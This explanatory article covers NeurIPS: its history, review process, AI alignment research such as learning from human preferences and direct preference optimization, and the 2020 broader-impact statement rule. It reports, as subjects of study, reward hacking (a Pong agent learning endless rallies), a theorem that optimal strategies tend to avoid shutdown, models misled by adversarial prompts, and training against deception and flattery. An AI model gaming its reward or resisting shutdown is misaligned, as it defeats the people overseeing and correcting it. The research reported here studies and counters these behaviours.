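# NeurIPS: AI safety research at the conference and its broader-impact requirement

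## What is NeurIPS, and how did ethics enter its programme before 2020?

The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) is a yearly scientific meeting on machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. The first meeting, in 1987, brought together engineers, physicists and neuroscientists interested in neural networks, both artificial and biological. Paper Copilot's *nips statistics*, a tally based on the proceedings, lists 90 papers for that year. The conference remained a specialists' meeting until the early 2010s, when neural networks with many layers began to beat other methods at recognising images and speech. According to NeurIPS (2025), 1,354 people attended in 2010, 8,008 in 2017 and 13,000 in 2019. About 26,000 registered in 2025.

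Until 2018 the conference was abbreviated as NIPS, which is also slang for nipples and an ethnic slur against Japanese people. Some attendees made sexual jokes about the name around the 2017 meeting, at a time when women in the field were speaking publicly about harassment at its conferences. The board polled past participants, found them divided, and kept the abbreviation in October 2018. A protest followed, including a petition by the machine-learning researcher Anima Anandkumar, and in November the board changed the abbreviation to NeurIPS but kept the full name.

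Machine learning researchers build their reputations largely on conference papers, rather than on journal articles as in most sciences. Reviewers judge these papers at full length, and the papers count as finished publications and appear within the year. Universities and company laboratories look for NeurIPS papers when they hire, and some national ranking schemes rate the conference highly. The listing site MyHuiban, in *Conference Information*, reports that NeurIPS has top grades from the China Computer Federation (A) and from Qualis, Brazil's scheme for rating publication venues (A1). A condition that NeurIPS attaches to submission therefore affects a large part of the field, including the many researchers whose papers it rejects.

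Submissions to NeurIPS rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, according to the conference's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). The 2025 figure covers the main track, which reviews full papers and publishes them in the proceedings. The program chairs, who run that year's review process and make the final decisions on papers, accepted 5,290 of those submissions, or 24.52%, a rate close to that of earlier years.

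*NeurIPS 2026*, an overview by ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers, reports 9,112 accepted items, up from 6,233 the year before. The 2026 total covers several tracks, so it is not comparable with the 5,290, and ELLIS gives no number of submissions from which to calculate an acceptance rate. The NeurIPS *2026 Conference* page lists the main meeting in Sydney from 6 to 12 December and satellites in Atlanta and Paris from 9 to 13 December. According to a NeurIPS newsletter (2026), this is the first time the conference has been scheduled at three sites.

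### A paper's way through review

Under the NeurIPS (2026) handbook for the main track, authors submit papers through OpenReview, the website that hosts the review. The 2026 deadline was 6 May. The main text may fill nine pages, not counting references, appendices and a compulsory checklist on research practice. The submission must not reveal who wrote it, and reviewers may not try to find out. Authors may still post a copy with their names on it elsewhere online, so anonymity depends partly on reviewers not searching for it.

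Authors also state what sort of contribution they are making. Reviewers get separate guidance for theoretical papers, reports of negative results, and risky ideas with preliminary evidence. This is meant to stop them from judging every paper as a new method that has to beat the old ones.

The reviewers are other researchers, many with papers of their own in the same round. They bid for the papers they would like to read, and software then assigns each paper to reviewers who are not its authors' close colleagues or recent co-authors. In 2025 the program chairs gave the bids less weight, after evidence that some reviewers had bid in bad faith to help particular authors. Each reviewer writes a report, marks the paper from 1 to 4 on quality, clarity, significance and originality, and gives an overall score from 1 to 6. A reviewer who sees a serious ethical problem can flag the paper for a separate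 ethics review. In 2026 NeurIPS planned an experiment in which every reviewer could use a conference-supplied AI model on some papers and no AI model on the rest.

An area chair oversees the reviews of a set of papers and recommends whether to accept or reject each one. After reading a paper's reviews, the area chair writes a first meta-review identifying the objections that could decide the outcome, so that the authors do not spend the reply period on trivial ones. The authors may answer each review in up to 10,000 characters and may add new results, but they cannot replace the paper. They then discuss it with the reviewers and the area chair, who later continue the discussion without them. The area chair writes a final meta-review and settles the recommendation with a senior area chair, who compares standards across about ten area chairs. The program chairs make the final decision.

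The program chairs wrote that in 2025 they had often sided with area chairs who argued for a paper against its reviewers. They had also rejected papers with high scores when an area chair found a serious flaw that the reviewers had missed. That year 20,518 reviewers, 1,663 area chairs and 199 senior area chairs handled the main track, with about thirteen papers for each area chair. The program chairs acknowledged that recruiting so many people brings in less experienced ones and makes decisions noisier. The same volunteers take on any further duties the conference gives reviewers, including ethical scrutiny.

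On 24 September, NeurIPS told authors whether their 2026 submissions had been accepted. Authors of accepted papers revise them and can add a tenth page, and at least one author must present each paper in person. NeurIPS then publishes the paper in the proceedings and makes its reviews public without the reviewers' names. If a paper is rejected, its authors can still choose to make it public, but it doesn't count as a NeurIPS publication.

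### Tracks, workshops and competitions

Two younger tracks run beside the main one, with their own chairs and criteria. NeurIPS does not let authors submit a paper to more than one track or move it between tracks later. The Datasets and Benchmarks track began in 2021. It takes papers that contribute material for other researchers to train and test their systems on, such as datasets or benchmarks (standard tasks with a score). Reviewers looking for new algorithms had tended to undervalue such work. In 2026 the track became Evaluations and Datasets.

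The position-paper track, which opened in 2025, is for papers that argue for a view about the field instead of reporting a new method or result. NeurIPS (2025) received nearly 700 submissions to the track in its first year, fully considered 496 and accepted 40 of those, about 8%. The track's chairs had wanted to accept few papers so that each would get wide attention. After complaints that this left too little room for differing views, they recommended a higher acceptance rate.

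A workshop is a one-day meeting on a single subject, proposed by researchers and selected by the conference. NeurIPS (2026) received 454 valid proposals for 2026 and accepted 102, of which 48 went to Sydney, 28 to Paris and 26 to Atlanta. At least two reviewers judged each proposal on its science, likely impact, organisers and speakers, and the workshop chairs then tried to balance the research areas.

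Workshop papers usually do not count as formal publications, so authors can present unfinished work and still submit it to the main track. A workshop is the easiest way for a new subject to enter NeurIPS, because its organisers have to persuade the conference only once that the subject deserves a one-day meeting, whereas a main-track author needs reviewers who already regard the subject as machine learning. Research on fairness entered this way, and workshops on AI safety followed.

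NeurIPS also hosts competitions (19 in 2025), in which the organisers set a task and a scoring rule, and teams submit entries before the meeting. Invited talks are not peer reviewed. The conference organisers choose the speakers, who address the whole conference, so a talk can present a subject to thousands of people who would never have gone to a workshop on it.

### Fairness, rigour and the first checklist

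In December 2014, Solon Barocas and Moritz Hardt held a workshop called Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning (FAT/ML) at the conference, which drew 2,581 people to Montreal that year. Lenders, employers and courts had begun to rely on models that learn from records of past decisions. Such a model can reproduce old discrimination even if no one intends it to, and the person affected may get no explanation. The workshop treated these concerns as research problems: how to define unfair treatment precisely enough to measure it, and how to open a model's decisions to inspection.

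FAT/ML moved to other conferences in the following years. In 2018 researchers from its community held the first meeting of a separate conference, FAT*, in New York. Now called the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), it gave computer scientists, lawyers and social scientists a conference focused on these questions. NeurIPS continued to publish mathematical work on fairness, but specialists now had another venue, and nothing required other NeurIPS authors to consider the subject.

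Kate Crawford, a scholar of the social effects of technology, addressed those other authors directly in *The Trouble with Bias*, a keynote at the 2017 meeting in Long Beach. Crawford argued that technical work had concentrated on harms of allocation, in which a system withholds a loan, a job or bail from members of some group. She said it had neglected harms of representation, in which a system demeans a group or reinforces a stereotype about it, whether or not anyone loses a resource. One example is an image search for chief executives that returns almost only men.

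The distinction affects what engineers can fix. They can measure whether a lender's model approves one group less often than another, and adjust it. It is much less clear what a neutral set of pictures of chief executives would contain. Most chief executives are men, and someone has to decide whether search results should reflect that or correct for it. Crawford concluded that bias was a social problem as well as a technical one, that researchers would need help from other disciplines, and that they would have to ask whether anyone should build certain classifiers at all. Researchers face that last question when they choose a project, long before they have a model to test for bias.

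A quarrel about scientific standards broke out at the same meeting. Ali Rahimi, then at Google, accepted an award with Benjamin Recht for a paper that had held up over ten years, and said in the speech that machine learning had become alchemy. Rahimi granted that alchemists had made real advances in metallurgy and glass, but said they had false theories about why their methods worked. Rahimi's example was batch normalisation, a technique that rescales the signals inside a neural network during training. Nearly everyone used it and repeated its inventors' explanation that it worked by reducing "internal covariate shift", though there was little evidence for this. Rahimi could accept poorly understood methods in a photo-sharing service, but machine learning was moving into health care and public debate, where Rahimi wanted systems based on tested knowledge.

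Yann LeCun, who then led AI research at Facebook, called the comparison insulting and wrong. He argued that engineers have often built things before anyone could explain them, noting that the telescope came before a theory of optics and the steam engine before thermodynamics. He had also seen researchers abandon neural networks for years, despite good results, largely because the theory was lacking, and he warned that demanding theory first could do the same damage again.

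Both researchers had a point. At the 2018 conference, Shibani Santurkar and colleagues reported experiments in which batch normalisation's success had little to do with internal covariate shift, which had been the standard explanation. The explanation was poor, as Rahimi suspected, but the technique was still useful. The two researchers were arguing about knowledge more than ethics, though Rahimi connected the subjects by arguing that how much rigour a paper needs depends in part on what people will use the method for.

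In 2019 the conference responded to the worry about rigour by changing what it required of authors. Joelle Pineau, of McGill University and Facebook, and her colleagues had worked on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. They ran one algorithm ten times on the same task, changing only the random numbers at the start, and split the runs into two groups of five. The two groups' average results differed so much that a reader could have taken them for the results of two different algorithms. An improvement reported from only a few runs might therefore be due to luck.

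Pineau led the reproducibility programme that NeurIPS introduced in 2019. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021) describe its three parts in *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist*: a code submission policy, a community reproducibility challenge, and a checklist in the submission process. The policy encouraged authors to release their code but did not require it for acceptance. Pineau and colleagues later reported that nearly three quarters of accepted papers came with code in 2019, up from about half the year before. The policy may not account for the whole increase, since releasing code was already becoming more common. In the challenge, volunteers, many of them students, picked accepted papers and tried to reproduce their results.

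On the checklist, authors reported whether they had stated their assumptions, how many times they had run each experiment, how they had chosen the settings and what computing equipment they had used. FAT/ML had reached only the people who chose to attend, and Crawford and Rahimi could only try to persuade an audience, but everyone who submitted a paper got the same checklist. Beygelzimer and colleagues, the program chairs for 2021, copied some of its wording into the broader checklist they introduced that year. The 2019 version covered only the quality of the science. In 2020, NeurIPS first required every author to address what a method might do to people once others used it.

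## What AI safety research has appeared at NeurIPS, and what did the conference add?

Well before 2020, some NeurIPS authors studied how AI systems could cause harm, because the technical problem interested them. AI safety research aims to prevent serious harm from AI systems, and alignment is the part that tries to make those systems pursue what people intend. Reinforcement learning needs a reward, a number that scores a program's behaviour, but for many tasks nobody knows how to write a formula for it. Much of the alignment work at NeurIPS started from this problem.

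### Learning from human preferences

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes a way to train a program using a reward learned from people's choices. The paper gives the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg. A designer could write a rough reward formula based on the robot's sensors, but the robot might then earn a high score without doing what anyone wanted. In the paper's method, a person watches two clips of the program's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. A neural network called a reward model learns to score clips so that the scores predict these choices, while the program trains to earn higher scores. People then compare clips of the program's newer behaviour, so they keep correcting the reward model as training goes on.

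If the reward model gives two clips total scores of R1 and R2, the probability that a person prefers the first is

P(first preferred) = exp(R1) / (exp(R1) + exp(R2))

where exp(R) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power R. Equal scores give a probability of one half. If the first clip scores 1 and the second scores 0, the probability is 2.718 / (2.718 + 1), or about 0.73. Scores of 101 and 100 give the same answer, because only the difference counts. Chess ratings work in a similar way: the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins.

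The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published this model of choice in 1952. The researchers trained the reward model with a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability it had assigned to the person's choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the person picks the first clip and 1.31 if they pick the second, so a choice the model rated less likely changes the scores more.

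With 700 comparisons, programs controlling simulated robots performed nearly as well as programs trained on the tasks' real reward formulas. Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, were more mixed. In the racing game Enduro, the method beat a standard algorithm trained on the real score, because people gave credit for any progress towards overtaking. In Qbert, it never got past the first level. The researchers also taught a simulated robot to do backflips, for which they had no reward formula, using 900 comparisons that took a person less than an hour.

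People had to keep giving feedback throughout training. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start, a program playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which led to endless rallies. This happened because the reward model had captured only part of the game, and the program learned to maximize that incomplete reward.

Christiano and colleagues described their method as a case of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had presented at the 2016 conference. That framework is a game in which a person and a robot both try to maximise the person's reward, but only the person knows what it is.

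In a paper at the 2020 conference, Nisan Stiennon and colleagues used the method to train models to write summaries. OpenAI then tried it on many kinds of instructions. Its large language model GPT-3 had learned to predict the next word on web pages, which is a different task from doing what a user asks, and it often invented facts or ignored the request. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired 40 contractors and retrained GPT-3 in three steps. GPT-3 first learned to imitate good answers that people had written to about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked several model answers to each of 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a reward model on the rankings. Finally, the researchers used reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts to train the language model to give answers that the reward model scored highly.

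Contractors preferred the resulting model, InstructGPT, to GPT-3 even when InstructGPT had 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) and GPT-3 had 175 billion. At equal size, they chose InstructGPT 85% of the time. On tasks where the answer should rely only on the text supplied, 21% of InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information, compared with 41% of GPT-3's. InstructGPT did not do significantly better on two tests of social bias. The training also lowered its scores on some older language benchmarks, which researchers call an alignment tax, but mixing in some of GPT-3's original training recovered much of the loss.

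Ouyang and colleagues noted that they had aligned the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and themselves, and not to human values in general. On 30 November 2022, during that year's conference in New Orleans, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained in much the same way.

Reinforcement learning made this procedure expensive and often unstable. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to get rid of both the reinforcement learning and the separate reward model. They began with the goal that earlier researchers had used: maximise the reward, minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the model before this stage of training. A number called β sets the size of the penalty. Mathematicians already knew the exact solution. The best possible model gives each answer y to a prompt x the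 probability

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

where π_ref is the reference model's probability, r is the reward, and Z(x) is a total that makes the probabilities add up to one. Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer, so nobody can compute it in practice. Solving for the reward instead gives

r(x,y) = β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

The formula for human choices uses only the difference between two answers' rewards. Both answers reply to the same prompt, so the term with Z(x) is the same for each and cancels. The remaining terms involve only probabilities that the two models give. The language model can therefore learn directly from the comparisons, using the change in the probability it gives an answer as that answer's reward score.

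Suppose β is 0.5 and training has doubled the probability of one answer and halved that of another. The difference in reward is then 0.5 × (log 2 + log 2), or 0.69, and the formula gives a probability of 2/3 that a person prefers the first answer. Each training step makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, with the largest changes where the model ranks the pair in the wrong order. The researchers found that without this weighting, the model's output could degenerate.

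The tests of direct preference optimization used models of up to 6 billion parameters. GPT-4, as judge, preferred the method's summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones about 61% of the time, against 57% for reinforcement learning at its best setting. When human judges compared the two methods directly, they chose direct preference optimization 58% of the time. These margins are small, and GPT-4's verdicts changed with the wording of its instructions, so the method's main advantage was that it did at least as well while being much simpler. Globerson, Saenko and colleagues (2023), in *Announcing the NeurIPS 2023 Paper Awards*, named the paper one of two runners-up in the main track.

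Other developers quickly adopted direct preference optimization. Meta used it to train Llama 3 in 2024, and *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes it as simpler to implement and more stable to train. The problem of programs exploiting a flawed reward persisted. Rafailov and other researchers reported at the 2024 conference that models trained this way also got worse when training pushed them too far from the reference model, although they had no separate reward model to exploit.

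By 2026, developers trained models using human comparisons, judgements by other AI models, and rewards that a computer can check, such as whether a program passes its tests. AI agents can now devise some of the training methods too. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 devised training to reduce ten faults, including deception and flattery. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. The agents could measure their own progress because all ten faults had public benchmarks, which many alignment problems do not yet have.

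### Theory, evaluation and recent papers

Other NeurIPS papers proved results about how rewards can go wrong. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), by Joar Skalse and colleagues, calls a substitute reward hackable if a program could raise it while lowering the true reward, the one people want. It proves that if a program may behave in any way, every substitute that ranks behaviours differently from the true reward is hackable, unless one of the two rewards is constant. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), by Alexander Turner and colleagues, proves that in many simplified environments the best strategy for most rewards keeps options open, for example by avoiding shutdown. Turner's theorems describe perfect strategies, so they do not by themselves predict what a trained system will do.

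Safety researchers also need to know whether dangerous abilities could appear without warning as models grow. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo won an outstanding-paper award in 2023 for arguing that many sudden jumps in ability come from all-or-nothing scoring, and that models improve steadily and predictably when scoring gives partial credit. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues replied at the 2024 conference that some abilities still appear abruptly even with partial credit, once a model's error in predicting text falls below a threshold.

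Globerson and colleagues also announced a benchmark prize for *DecodingTrust*, by Boxin Wang and colleagues. *DecodingTrust* found that GPT-4 was usually more trustworthy than its predecessor on standard tests but more vulnerable to prompts written to mislead it, possibly because it followed instructions more precisely. Attacks and defences are a large research area of their own at NeurIPS. In 2023, Schroeder de Witt, Milani and colleagues held a NeurIPS workshop, *Multi-Agent Security*, that brought security specialists together with researchers in AI safety and governance.

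Two papers from the 2025 meeting also examine reward models. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, by Noam Razin and colleagues, was a spotlight paper (Princeton University, 2025), a distinction the conference gives to a minority of accepted work. They proved that a reward model can rank every answer correctly and still teach badly. If the reward model gives nearly equal scores to the answers that a language model tends to produce, training hardly changes the language model.

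*Artificial Hivemind*, by Liwei Jiang and colleagues, received one of the seven best-paper or runner-up awards from NeurIPS (2025). It reported that models from different developers give strikingly similar answers to open-ended questions, and that reward models match human ratings less well where people disagree. The 2017 formula has the same limitation because it gives each answer one score, which cannot represent two people who want different things.

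### Workshops, competitions and side events

The 2017 meeting in Long Beach, where Christiano and colleagues presented their paper, also hosted a workshop called Aligned Artificial Intelligence, which Hadfield-Menell helped organise. Workshops on Cooperative AI in 2020 and 2021 covered how AI systems can work with people and with each other when their interests partly conflict. The 2022 ML Safety Workshop had a wider scope, from models that fail on unusual inputs to the monitoring of deployed systems, and offered prizes for discussing how a paper related to existential risk.

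Competitions at NeurIPS gave researchers a common task. In 2021 and 2022, Rohin Shah and colleagues ran one in the video game Minecraft with goals that had no reward formula, such as building a waterfall and photographing it. People compared the entries and chose the better ones, much as in the 2017 experiments. The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity founded in 2021, helped run competitions at the 2023 and 2024 meetings that tested whether AI agents cooperate with unfamiliar partners.

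At least ten of the 102 workshops NeurIPS accepted for 2026 are about agent safety, evaluation or interpretability (the study of what happens inside a neural network).

| Subject | Workshop | City |
|---|---|---|
| Agent safety | Agents in the Wild: Safety, Security, and Beyond | Sydney |
| Agent safety | Who Verifies the Agents? | Sydney |
| Evaluation | Trustworthy AI Evaluation | Sydney |
| Evaluation | Can We Trust the Judge? | Atlanta |
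| Evaluation | Evaluation of Interactive Agents | Atlanta |
| Evaluation | Grounded User Simulation for Model Evaluation and Training | Paris |
| Interpretability | Interpretability as a Science | Sydney |
| Interpretability | Interpreting Agent Behavior | Sydney |
| Interpretability | XAI4Science | Sydney |
| Interpretability | Interpretability for Discovery | Atlanta |

Some of these are only partly about safety. XAI4Science and Interpretability for Discovery, for instance, are mainly about extracting scientific knowledge from models. *The Third Workshop on Agents in the Wild* is more clearly about safety, and argues that agents with outside tools and lasting memory can fail in ways that existing safeguards do not cover. *Can We Trust AI Evaluation?*, a workshop on evaluation, asks when test results are strong enough to justify deploying a system. It warns that repeated use of a benchmark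 can inflate scores, and that small changes to a test can alter its result.

Other meetings are held alongside the conference but are not part of it. FAR AI, a non-profit research organisation, runs the Alignment Workshop series for researchers from universities, companies and government. It held one in New Orleans in December 2023, when NeurIPS (2023) was in the city, and *San Diego Alignment Workshop* (2025) records another on 1 and 2 December 2025, immediately before that year's conference. The organisers choose their own guests and programme, but many of the people they want to invite are already travelling to the same city for NeurIPS.

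### Did the venue matter?

NeurIPS offered safety researchers peer review, which many of their usual outlets lack. Reviewers can check a proof or ask for a missing experiment, and universities recognise NeurIPS papers when they hire. However, few reviewers specialise in alignment, so they are better able to judge whether a method works than whether it would make a future system safer.

The conference also introduced alignment to researchers who were not looking for it. A prize for direct preference optimization brought the method to the attention of people who only wanted a cheaper way to train a chatbot. The 2025 meeting included *Human-AI Alignment* (Shen, Gordon and colleagues, 2025), a two-and-a-half-hour tutorial in which Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, spoke about a safety argument for a proposed design called Scientist AI.

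There is less evidence that NeurIPS recruited people to the field. In *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, Lee and Arcuschin Moreno report that more than 600 people attended the 2025 workshop on that subject, or about 2% of the conference's registrations, but many may already have worked on interpretability. There is clearer evidence that a NeurIPS meeting led to new work. In *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods*, Srinivas (2026) traces a paper at another conference in 2026 to a workshop that he and several colleagues organised at NeurIPS in 2023.

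The dates of the main papers are evidence against a large role for the conference. OpenAI made InstructGPT the default model for its customers in January 2022, about ten months before the NeurIPS meeting, so peer review did not influence that decision. Christiano et al. and Rafailov et al. also posted their papers online about six months before presenting them. But each group posted within a month of the submission deadline for its year, which suggests that the deadline at least affected when they finished.

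Other influential work never went through a conference, so the NeurIPS proceedings leave out much of the field. One example is Anthropic's 2022 preprint on Constitutional AI, a method in which an AI model judges answers against written principles. Rafailov and colleagues tested their method on 170,000 dialogues that Anthropic had released with another such preprint. Chen and colleagues published their 2026 results on Anthropic's blog.

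Safety research does not depend on NeurIPS in particular. The workshop Agents in the Wild began in 2026 at ICLR, where it drew 235 submissions, according to ICML's *The Second Workshop on Agents in the Wild* (2026). It moved to ICML and then to NeurIPS in the same year. FAR AI has also planned meetings around other conferences. *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026) describes a July meeting in the city that hosted ICML. These organisers need a large gathering of machine-learning researchers, which any of the three conferences can provide. NeurIPS probably did more to spread alignment research and bring its authors together than to start it.

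Some alignment researchers want a separate outlet. The founders of Alignment Journal write in *an alignment journal coming soon* that existing publications serve foundational alignment research poorly. In *an alignment journal features and policies* they say that online forums are fast but review most work unevenly, and that workshop papers carry little weight when scientists explain AI risks to the public. They want to match the prestige of the machine-learning conferences while publishing faster. The journal is now open for submissions, pays its reviewers and publishes a summary of the reviews with every paper. Hadfield-Menell sits on its senior editorial board and Christiano on its advisory board.

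## Why did NeurIPS require broader-impact statements, and what did authors write?

In 2020 NeurIPS required all authors to write about the possible consequences of their work, whether or not they studied AI safety. The idea dates from March 2018, when twelve computer scientists posted a proposal on the blog of the Future of Computing Academy, a group within the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society.

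### The 2018 proposal

Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues wrote in *It's Time to Do Something* (2021, the archived copy of that post) that computing researchers habitually described the benefits of their work and left out the harms. They compared this to doctors writing about a treatment's benefits but not its side effects.

They wanted peer reviewers to insist that papers and grant proposals discuss all reasonable impacts, good and bad, and cite earlier research or reputable journalism as support. As a first test of what was reasonable, they suggested that authors address any relevant harm that had received significant media coverage. Someone proposing to automate a common task would have to discuss the people paid to do it. Authors would also suggest laws or further research that could reduce the harm.

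Hecht and colleagues were stricter about funding than about publication. They wanted reviewers to be very critical of grant proposals for research likely to do more harm than good, arguing that taxpayers should not have to pay for research that hurts them. They thought conferences, including NIPS, should still publish such research, but that a researcher who kept choosing harmful projects should find it hard to get a job or a promotion, as a plagiarist would.

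Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021), in *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, measured how often influential papers mentioned harm before the rule. They read the abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion of the 100 most-cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML, another leading machine-learning conference, in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. Ninety-eight did not mention any possible harm, one mentioned it without discussing it, and one discussed it. Two people rated 40 of the papers independently and mostly agreed. The researchers did not choose the sample to represent less-cited papers, which may have been different.

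The same study casts doubt on part of the 2018 diagnosis, because 68 of the papers also did not mention any need of society, and only four made a rigorous case that they served one. Authors mostly promoted their work on technical grounds, such as performance, which 96 papers stressed. One-sided claims of social benefit may well have been common in computing as a whole, which Hecht and colleagues were writing about, but authors more often ignored society in the best-known machine-learning papers.

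### What NeurIPS asked for

The program chairs announced the rule in February 2020. NeurIPS's *Call For Papers* (2020) required a statement of each paper's potential broader impact, "including its ethical aspects and future societal consequences", and told authors to discuss both positive and negative outcomes. The statement did not count toward the paper's eight-page limit. If a paper was accepted, its authors also had to disclose their funding and competing interests.

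The chairs explained that machine learning was having an increasingly pervasive effect, so researchers should consider malicious uses and the consequences of failure as well as the benefits. Deborah Raji, then a fellow at the AI Now Institute, said in VentureBeat's *NeurIPS requires AI researchers to account for societal impact and financial conflicts* (2020) that the rule might be a response to questionable papers at recent conferences, such as one on a program that generated comments and could spread misinformation. Organisers had also suggested at the 2019 meeting that authors might have to report their models' carbon footprint, but the 2020 call did not include this.

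In its answers to authors' questions, NeurIPS (2020) said they could declare the section "not applicable" if their work was very theoretical, or so general that they foresaw no particular application. It supplied a model sentence stating that the work had no foreseeable societal consequence. It suggested that other papers discuss possible benefits, possible harms, and what might happen if the system failed. It also referred authors to the proposal by Hecht and colleagues and to a guide from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group then at Oxford.

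NeurIPS's *Reviewer Guidelines* (2020) asked reviewers whether authors had adequately addressed the broader impact of their work ("yes", "no" or "partially"). NeurIPS promised not to reject a paper solely because of its statement. In a separate question, reviewers could flag the research itself for ethics review, which could lead to rejection.

Jessica Hullman (2020), in *The NeurIPS 2020 broader impacts experiment*, pointed out that this arrangement gave authors a reason to keep quiet about dangers that reviewers would probably miss. If an author described such a danger candidly, a reviewer might flag the paper, and the chairs might then reject it on ethical grounds. Hullman, a computer scientist who did not publish at NeurIPS, supported the aim of making researchers think about harm, but found the organisers' messages about the purpose of the statements confusing.

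Hullman also quoted the program chairs, who reported that about 9% of submissions had no broader-impact section. The chairs rejected none of them for that reason but required the section in the final version of every accepted paper.

### How the rule differed from other kinds of oversight

Other fields already had ways to make researchers consider harm. Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021), in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*, compared the NeurIPS rule with three of them, including the institutional review board, a committee that usually has to approve research on people before it begins. Some of the group, including Jan Leike, had also written the guide NeurIPS recommended. Leike had co-written the 2017 paper on learning from human preferences.

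| Scheme | Research covered | Effects considered | Good or bad effects | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS rule | All but very theoretical work | The research and its later uses | Both | Late |
| Institutional review boards | Research on people | The research itself | Both | Early |
| Some ACM conferences | Varies | The research itself | Both | Late |
| Funders | All | The research and its later uses | Mainly good | Early |

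The NeurIPS rule had the widest scope, but authors wrote their statements after finishing the research. A review board can make researchers redesign a study, and a funder can refuse to pay for it. A NeurIPS author who discovered a serious danger while writing the statement could still warn readers or withdraw the paper. Writing one could influence the choice of projects only later, if authors remembered the exercise when planning their next project.

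Narrower questions had also caused problems for earlier schemes. In 2015 the ACM conference SIGCOMM received a paper that measured internet censorship through the browsers of thousands of people, without their knowledge or consent. After a long debate, the programme committee published it with a statement at the top about the ethical controversy. Prunkl and colleagues concluded that a conference has difficulty enforcing ethical norms that its community has not agreed on.

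A British experiment with research funding was closer to the NeurIPS requirement. Richard Owen and Nicola Goldberg studied nanoscience researchers who had to list the environmental, health and societal risks of their projects when they applied for a grant. Very few discussed environmental effects, and none discussed future effects on society. Most wrote about smaller matters such as laboratory safety. Some told interviewers they felt unqualified to assess these risks, while those who considered larger effects had brought in specialists from other disciplines. The applicants had a stronger reason than NeurIPS authors to take the task seriously, because they had money at stake.

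Prunkl and colleagues still expected some benefits. Researchers know the limits of their own methods and might notice a danger long before regulators do, which would give engineers and lawmakers more time to respond. Writing about consequences might also become a habit and influence which projects researchers choose. A large collection of statements would show which risks researchers agreed on and which they disputed.

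### Objections and replies

*Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time* (Abuhamad and Rheault, 2020) reports an anonymous survey of what researchers thought of the rule. The survey, advertised on social media and in research groups' online channels, got 50 responses, 37 from people who had submitted a paper to NeurIPS that year. People with strong opinions may have been more likely to answer, so the percentages are only a rough guide, but the comments record the objections in researchers' own words.

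Many objected that nobody can predict what others will do with a piece of research. "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels," one respondent wrote. Hecht and colleagues had anticipated this objection in 2018, replying that researchers already make predictions when they claim that their work will benefit society, and that some harms are easy to foresee, such as the loss of driving jobs to autonomous vehicles. This is a good answer to authors who promise social benefits, but it has less force against the many machine-learning authors who, as Birhane and colleagues found, make no such promise. Even supporters of the aim, such as Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford (2020) in *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment*, warned that predicting harms is far from trivial.

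Others argued that machine-learning researchers were the wrong people to assess broader impacts. According to VentureBeat, Roger Grosse, of the Vector Institute in Toronto, complained that the policy would trivialise important issues that should be left to researchers who specialise in them. Grosse suggested requiring impact statements from the conference's corporate sponsors instead. Raji replied that this was a misunderstanding of a researcher's responsibility, especially when companies turn results into products so quickly. Joe Redmon, who created the widely used object-detection system YOLO, had stopped doing computer-vision research because of its possible uses. Redmon said that hardly any work on facial recognition would get published if researchers took its broader impact seriously.

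Raji and Grosse could both be right, because people can have a duty to consider a question they are not trained to answer. Prunkl and colleagues shared Grosse's worry, noting that it would seem odd to ask ethicists to judge whether a computer could feasibly carry out some definition of fairness. They proposed giving authors examples, training and access to specialists. In the survey, however, 31 of the 37 people who had submitted papers said they and their co-authors had written the statement without outside help.

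Some respondents resented the extra work, which one called a burden on "already overworked researchers". But the vast majority spent less than two hours on the statement, and almost half did not find it challenging. Respondents also had little reason to do more. Over three quarters believed the statement had not affected the decision on their paper, and nearly 90% said it was unclear how reviewers would judge it.

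Finally, critics expected boilerplate. Hecht and colleagues had conceded in 2018 that some authors would reuse stock paragraphs, but thought that even these would be better than papers that never mentioned harm. Prunkl and colleagues were less sure, because a statement that left out the main risks could give readers a false sense of security, and researchers who saw ethics as a formality might come to resent it. Who is right depends partly on who uses the statements. Stock paragraphs do little damage if everyone skips them, but they could mislead an official who mistakes them for a proper assessment. Researchers have mostly studied what authors wrote, so there is little evidence about how anyone used the statements.

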